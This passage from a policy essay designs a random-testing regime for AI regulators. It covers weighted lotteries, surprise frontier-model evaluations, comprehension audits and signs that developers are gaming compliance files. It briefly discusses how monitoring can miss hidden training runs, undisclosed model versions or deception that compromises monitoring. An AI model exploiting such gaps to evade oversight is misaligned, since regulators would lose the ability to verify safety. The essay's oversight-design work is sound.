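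1. Before any files arrive, the regulator announces that it will test five in every twelve weak files. It publishes the general grounds for calling a file weak and deposits the exact scoring weights with an audit office.
2. It formally requests every document it will use, and has an independent organisation repeat a sample of the claims. A file that fails these back-checks counts as weak.
3. It draws 10 of the 24 weak files for a targeted test.
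4. It puts the other 90 files, weak and strong, into one lottery and draws 7. It spreads the 17 tests over the year and keeps the dates secret.
5. It holds back 3 tests for complaints, incidents and tips. In October, it adds any that are left to the lottery.
6. Before each draw, it records every system's chance of a test, so that it can weight the results later.

The table shows what each part finds on average if half (an invented figure) of the alerts that trigger a reserve test are right. The table leaves out the back-checks, which would make polishing less reliable.

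| Use | Tests, honest files | Faults found | Tests, all 16 firms polish | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak files at a fixed rate | 10 | 6.7 | 3 | 0 |
| Lottery | 7 | 1.0 | 14 | 2.9 |
| Reserve | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Total | 20 | 9.2 | 20 | 4.4 |

Without a reserve, the regulator would find 9.1 faults in an honest year. With a reserve, it would find at least that many if at least 46% of alerts are right. If no alerts come in and all 3 tests go to the lottery, the regulator would find only 8.1.

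The plan also discourages firms from polishing their files. With a loss of 10 million euros, polishing saves a firm at most 3.8 million and costs 6 million. With a loss of 40 million, polishing costs 9.1 million, including the remaining risk of a test, so a firm that can repair its system for 8 million does that instead. If more than 28 files are weak, the targeted draw leaves fewer than 5 tests for the lottery, and the regulator should lower the rate.

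The reserve is mainly for tests prompted by information from outside the firm, because testing only the firms that report their own incidents would reward firms for not reporting. If a self-reported incident is too serious to ignore, the regulator can test that system and also a similar one whose developer reported nothing. Using two of the three reserve tests this way is a serious drawback, but it makes staying silent a less reliable way to avoid a test.

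### Weighting the lottery by risk

Each of the 90 files in the lottery has a 7.8% chance of a test, whether the system ranks applicants for one employer or for a thousand. Weighting the draw by risk can save a lot of work. *Risk-Targeted Selection of Agricultural Holdings for Post-Epidemic Surveillance* estimated that inspectors who knew each farm's risk would need to visit 184 farms to have a 95% chance of detecting a disease that was still present, compared with 945 if they chose farms at random. Targeting still helped when inspectors knew the risk for only 20% of farms.

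Those risk estimates came from models of how the disease spreads and is detected, and the sampling plan doesn't change how a disease behaves. An AI regulator should similarly base its weights on facts that a firm can't easily change, such as the number of users, the sector and past incidents. It should leave the quality of the file out of the weights, because the targeted draw already uses it.

*Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) showed that, in a simple model of security screening, drawing in proportion to risk works no better than ignoring risk. Under this method, a system that is 16 times as risky is 16 times as likely to be drawn. Suppose exactly one of 100 systems is faulty. Each of 20 high-risk systems has a 4% chance of being the faulty one, and each of the other 80 has a 0.25% chance. The regulator draws a system, tests it,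 puts it back and draws again until it finds the fault.

If p is the probability that a particular system is the faulty one and q is its chance in each draw, finding the fault there takes 1/q draws on average. Over all systems, the expected number of draws is the sum of p/q. This sum is smallest when

q = √p / (sum of √p over all systems)

so a system 16 times as likely to be faulty gets drawn 4 times as often.

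| Chance of being drawn | Draws if the fault is in a high-risk system | Draws if it is in a low-risk system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Proportional to risk | 25 | 400 | 100 |
| Proportional to the square root of risk | 40 | 160 | 64 |

Proportional weighting wastes draws because it repeatedly selects high-risk systems that have already passed. The square-root rule allocates half of its draws to the 80 low-risk systems, where a fault would otherwise stay hidden for a very long time.

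Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, set out the conditions under which the rule is optimal:

- There is exactly one faulty item.
- The inspector knows every item's probability, and these probabilities don't change.
- The inspector draws at random, with replacement, and doesn't use the results of earlier tests.
- A test always reveals the fault.
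- The aim is to minimise the average number of tests, with no limit on how many there are.

Hardly any of this describes an AI regulator, which has a list of its 100 systems, expects several faults and must stop after 20 tests. Hoogstrate and Klaassen show that an inspector with a list does best by starting with the riskiest item and working down, which takes 20.5 tests on average in the example above. They also give a version for imperfect tests, in which the weight is the square root of the ratio of p to the detection power. If tests find only a quarter of the faults in one kind of system, that kind is drawn twice as often as an equally risky kind whose faults are always found. Press admits this seems counterintuitive, and compares ignoring systems whose faults are hard to find to searching only under the lamppost.

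The drawback of working down the list is that firms would know which systems the regulator never tests. Neither paper models how firms would respond, so the square-root rule is a sensible compromise for AI but has not been proven optimal.

Suppose 10 of the 90 systems in the lottery are 16 times as risky as the rest. Under the square-root rule, each of the 10 has about a 23% chance of a test and each of the others 5.8%. Proportional weights would change these chances to 47% and 2.9%. At a loss of 40 million euros, strong files must be tested at a rate of at least 5% to make repairs as cheap as polishing, so proportional weights would not deter the developers of the other 80 systems from polishing. The regulator can also multiply each system's probability of a fault by the harm the fault would do before taking the square root, which minimises the harm-weighted wait by the same algebra.

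The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has used a weighted lottery to choose among ordinary chemical plants. OPCW (2011) describes a one-step random selection in which several algorithms together set each plant's probability. According to OPCW (2022), the organisation sorts a country's uninspected plants into three equal pools by their relevance to the weapons ban, and about 70% of all inspections come from the top pool. The median relevance scores in the three pools were 47, 9 and 1. If these scores measured risk and the pools were always the same size, the top pool would get 63% of inspections under the square-root rule and 82% under proportional weights, so the actual share falls between the two.

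### Frontier models: test them all and draw lots inside

A lottery among firms makes little sense for frontier models. If there were eight leading developers and each had a 20% chance of a test, the regulator would test one or two a year and might skip the most capable model on the market. It should instead test every major model and randomly choose what to test, when to test it, and which version to use.

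The EU's AI Office might just manage this. The 36 people that Stan counted in its evaluation unit could finish at most 99 evaluations of a single risk a year. If half their time goes to reading files, handling complaints and building tests, 49 remain. Suppose developers release 12 major models a year, and the office checks the Code of Practice's four risks:

- **At release, 24 evaluations.** Each model gets one for the risk where failure would do the most harm and one for a risk drawn from the other three.
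- **During the year, 12 surprise retests.** Each month, the office draws one of the 48 combinations of model and risk, and tests the version then in use.
- **In reserve, 13 evaluations.** These are for incidents, alerts and follow-ups after a failed test.

A risk that wasn't the obvious choice for an evaluation still has about a 48% chance of getting one within the year. If a developer would lose 40 million euros when an evaluation finds a safeguard missing, leaving it out costs 19 million on average, so a safeguard that costs 8 million is worth building. It would not be worth building if the loss were below 17 million, or below 33 million if evaluations detected only half of the missing safeguards.

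Drawing which versions to test is as important as drawing test dates. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an audit finds that a company's flagship product is well controlled but misses a riskier system elsewhere. Developers also run internal research models, previews for partners and versions adapted for particular customers, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The regulator needs a complete list of these to draw from, but a developer could hide a version by leaving it off. Records of how the developer used its computing power can help reveal missing versions.

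American audit regulation already combines regular inspections of large firms with random selection of some of the audits reviewed. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. According to its *Basics of Inspections*, the PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others generally at least once every three years. It doesn't review all of a firm's audits. It selects some by risk and others at random, and the firm has no chance to influence the choice, according to its *2026 Inspections Procedures*.

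CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* reports that the board will shift its main focus to firms' systems of quality control, while keeping "a baseline of traditional file reviews". If an AI regulator similarly shifted from testing models to reviewing how developers manage risk, it would again be judging developers largely by their documents. It should therefore set a minimum number of live tests before making such a change.

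A regulator can even pick individual pieces of work inside a developer at random. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, worry that staff no longer understand the code and experiments that AI produces for them. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and have the people responsible explain it, without AI doing the analysis or answering for them. The auditors would prepare without telling these people, then give them too little notice to learn the material before the meeting. After a failed audit, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work.

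Nobody has reported trying this yet, but a large developer produces enough work for real statistics. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it takes to see at least one failure:

| True failure rate | 50% chance of seeing one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Once a check fails, the regulator should check that developer more often. Burnat and Davidson simulated audits of a firm that exaggerated all the time. An auditor that checked every round after finding a suspicious gap left half as much exaggeration unchecked as one that kept checking every third round, even though it had started with fewer audits.

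### How the plan compares with the proposed assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first of their four assurance levels as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Use of sampling or surprise | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | None specified | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
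| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Auditors repeat a sample of the developer's own evaluations | Problems in systems nobody sampled, hidden training runs |
| 3 | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Auditors monitor continuously and may examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware |
| 4 | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Inspections at short notice or without any | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

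A 20-day evaluation by four people is closest to level 1. The plan adds the repeated claims of level 2 and, by choosing test dates at random, the surprise of level 4. Both can start before the new monitoring hardware that level 4 requires is available. But the tests would still be shallow, and the AI Office would still miss a hidden training run.

The four levels also don't specify how the regulator should choose what to sample. A level 2 auditor who repeats evaluations the developer suggests will learn much less than one who picks them at random. If private auditors cover the leading developers at level 2, the regulator could use some of its own evaluations to repeat their measurements.

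### Warning signs

A plan can fail while its yearly report looks excellent. These are the most useful signs in the running example:

| Sign | Healthy | Failing | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults behind strong files | 5% | 22% | 4 or more faults in 25 tests |
| Faults behind weak files | 67% | 0% | 3 clean tests in a row |
| Scores close to the cut-off | As many just above as just below | Most just above | At least 15 of the 20 nearest files above it |
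| Average file score rises by 10 points | Test results improve as much | Test results stay flat | About 20 systems tested in both years |
| Planted faults that testers find | 80% | 40% | 5 or fewer out of 10 |

The first two rows compare a year in which firms write honest files with one in which all 16 firms polish theirs, so that all 20 faulty systems have files among the 92 strong ones.

Tests of systems with weak files give the quickest warning that the plan is failing. If firms write their files honestly, there is less than a 3% chance that three of these tests in a row will be clean. If tests find only half of the faults, it takes eight clean tests in a row to give the same warning. A run of clean tests could also mean that firms have repaired the faults.

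Testing systems with strong files can show whether firms repaired their systems or only polished the files. About 4% of these systems would be faulty after genuine repairs, compared with 22% after polishing. In 25 such tests, four or more faults would turn up about 4% of the time in a healthy market and 82% of the time if all 16 firms had polished their files. The plan takes about four years to run 25 of these tests if firms are honest, but only two if they all polish, because more tests are assigned by lottery as weak files disappear.

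Partial polishing is much harder to detect. If 8 firms polish, 14% of strong files hide a fault, and distinguishing that rate from 5% takes about 60 tests, or almost seven years. To detect a slow drift, a regulator will have to rely on back-checks, which are cheaper and far more numerous than live tests.

The regulator can check for bunching around the cut-off using the scores it already has. It should compare the pattern with earlier years, in case more files have always been on one side. If the cut-off is public, some firms may have improved their systems just enough to reach it. If the weights are secret, firms shouldn't be able to target the cut-off so precisely, so a cluster just above it suggests a leak.

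The figure for rising scores assumes that the gap between a system's reported and measured improvement has a standard deviation of about 15 points. The lottery rarely picks the same system two years in a row, so the regulator would have to retest some systems deliberately or use back-checks here too. It should also look at each measure separately. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which AI companies compete on published benchmarks. In the simulation, keeping the test questions and their weights private narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The simulation is meant to generate hypotheses, not forecasts, but its results are a good reason not to rely on an average across measures.

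The last sign concerns the regulator, since good results can also come from more lenient inspections. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) raises the suspicion that the PCAOB is under pressure to overlook problems at the largest audit firms. This is an allegation, and better audits would produce the same results. To distinguish these explanations, someone outside the regulator should plant faults for inspectors to find, because the number of planted faults doesn't depend on how well firms behave.

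With five signs to watch, a healthy scheme has roughly a one-in-seven chance of showing at least one by luck. Stricter thresholds would reduce false alarms but delay real ones. When Burnat and Davidson corrected for repeated checks, the average time to catch a firm that reported only its best estimate rose from 2.7 to 4.2 rounds. It is probably better to keep the thresholds and respond to a single sign with more tests instead of an accusation. If two signs agree, the regulator should assume that polishing has become easy and move tests from weak files to the lottery the following year.

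### Cost, trade secrets and small firms

At half a million euros each, 20 tests cost 10 million a year, or about 1.1 million for every fault found in an honest year. Most of the benefit should come from repairs that firms make before anyone tests them. If firms lose enough from a detected fault that all 16 repair their systems, each repair costs about 0.6 million in testing and 8 million for the repair work. Nobody has good figures yet for the harm an average fault does, but if it is less than about 8.6 million euros, the plan costs society more than it saves, and the regulator should limit it to more dangerous systems.

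Developers can reasonably object that testers may leak their secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen, and every outsider with access adds to the risk. But as *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* points out, limits on what auditors can see also give developers opportunities to act strategically. Restricting where information can go is therefore better than restricting what testers can see. Testers can work on the developer's premises or on locked-down computers, and the regulator can split sensitive material among them so that nobody sees everything. Some software lets both sides keep their secrets during a test, but so far developers have tried it only on small systems that weren't in use. Many tests of hiring programs don't need access to sensitive material.

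The burden on small firms is harder to justify. If a test takes up 200,000 euros of staff time, it costs 0.02% of turnover for a company that turns over 1 billion euros a year, but 10% for a start-up that turns over 2 million. Small firms are also more likely to submit a weak file for a sound system, because they have nobody to write a better file. Under the plan, the chance of a test is 46% for a weak file and 7.8% for a strong one, so a start-up with a harmless system could be about six times as likely to be tested as a large competitor with good writers.

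The PCAOB's three-year cycle is one precedent for testing small firms less often. However, a sharp threshold would give firms a reason to stay just below it, and deterring a small firm may take a higher test rate because its fines are lower. The square-root rule reduces the burden more gradually. If risk rises in proportion to the number of users, a system with a sixteenth of the users is selected for testing a quarter as often. The regulator can set a minimum rate to preserve deterrence.

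A standard form that requires facts instead of essays would also help small firms, although it would make polishing somewhat easier for everyone. The regulator could also repay the staff costs of firms whose systems pass a lottery test. In a year when firms report honestly, this would cover about six firms and cost about 1.2 million euros. The money should come from a separate budget, because otherwise the regulator could save money by not testing firms it expects to pass.
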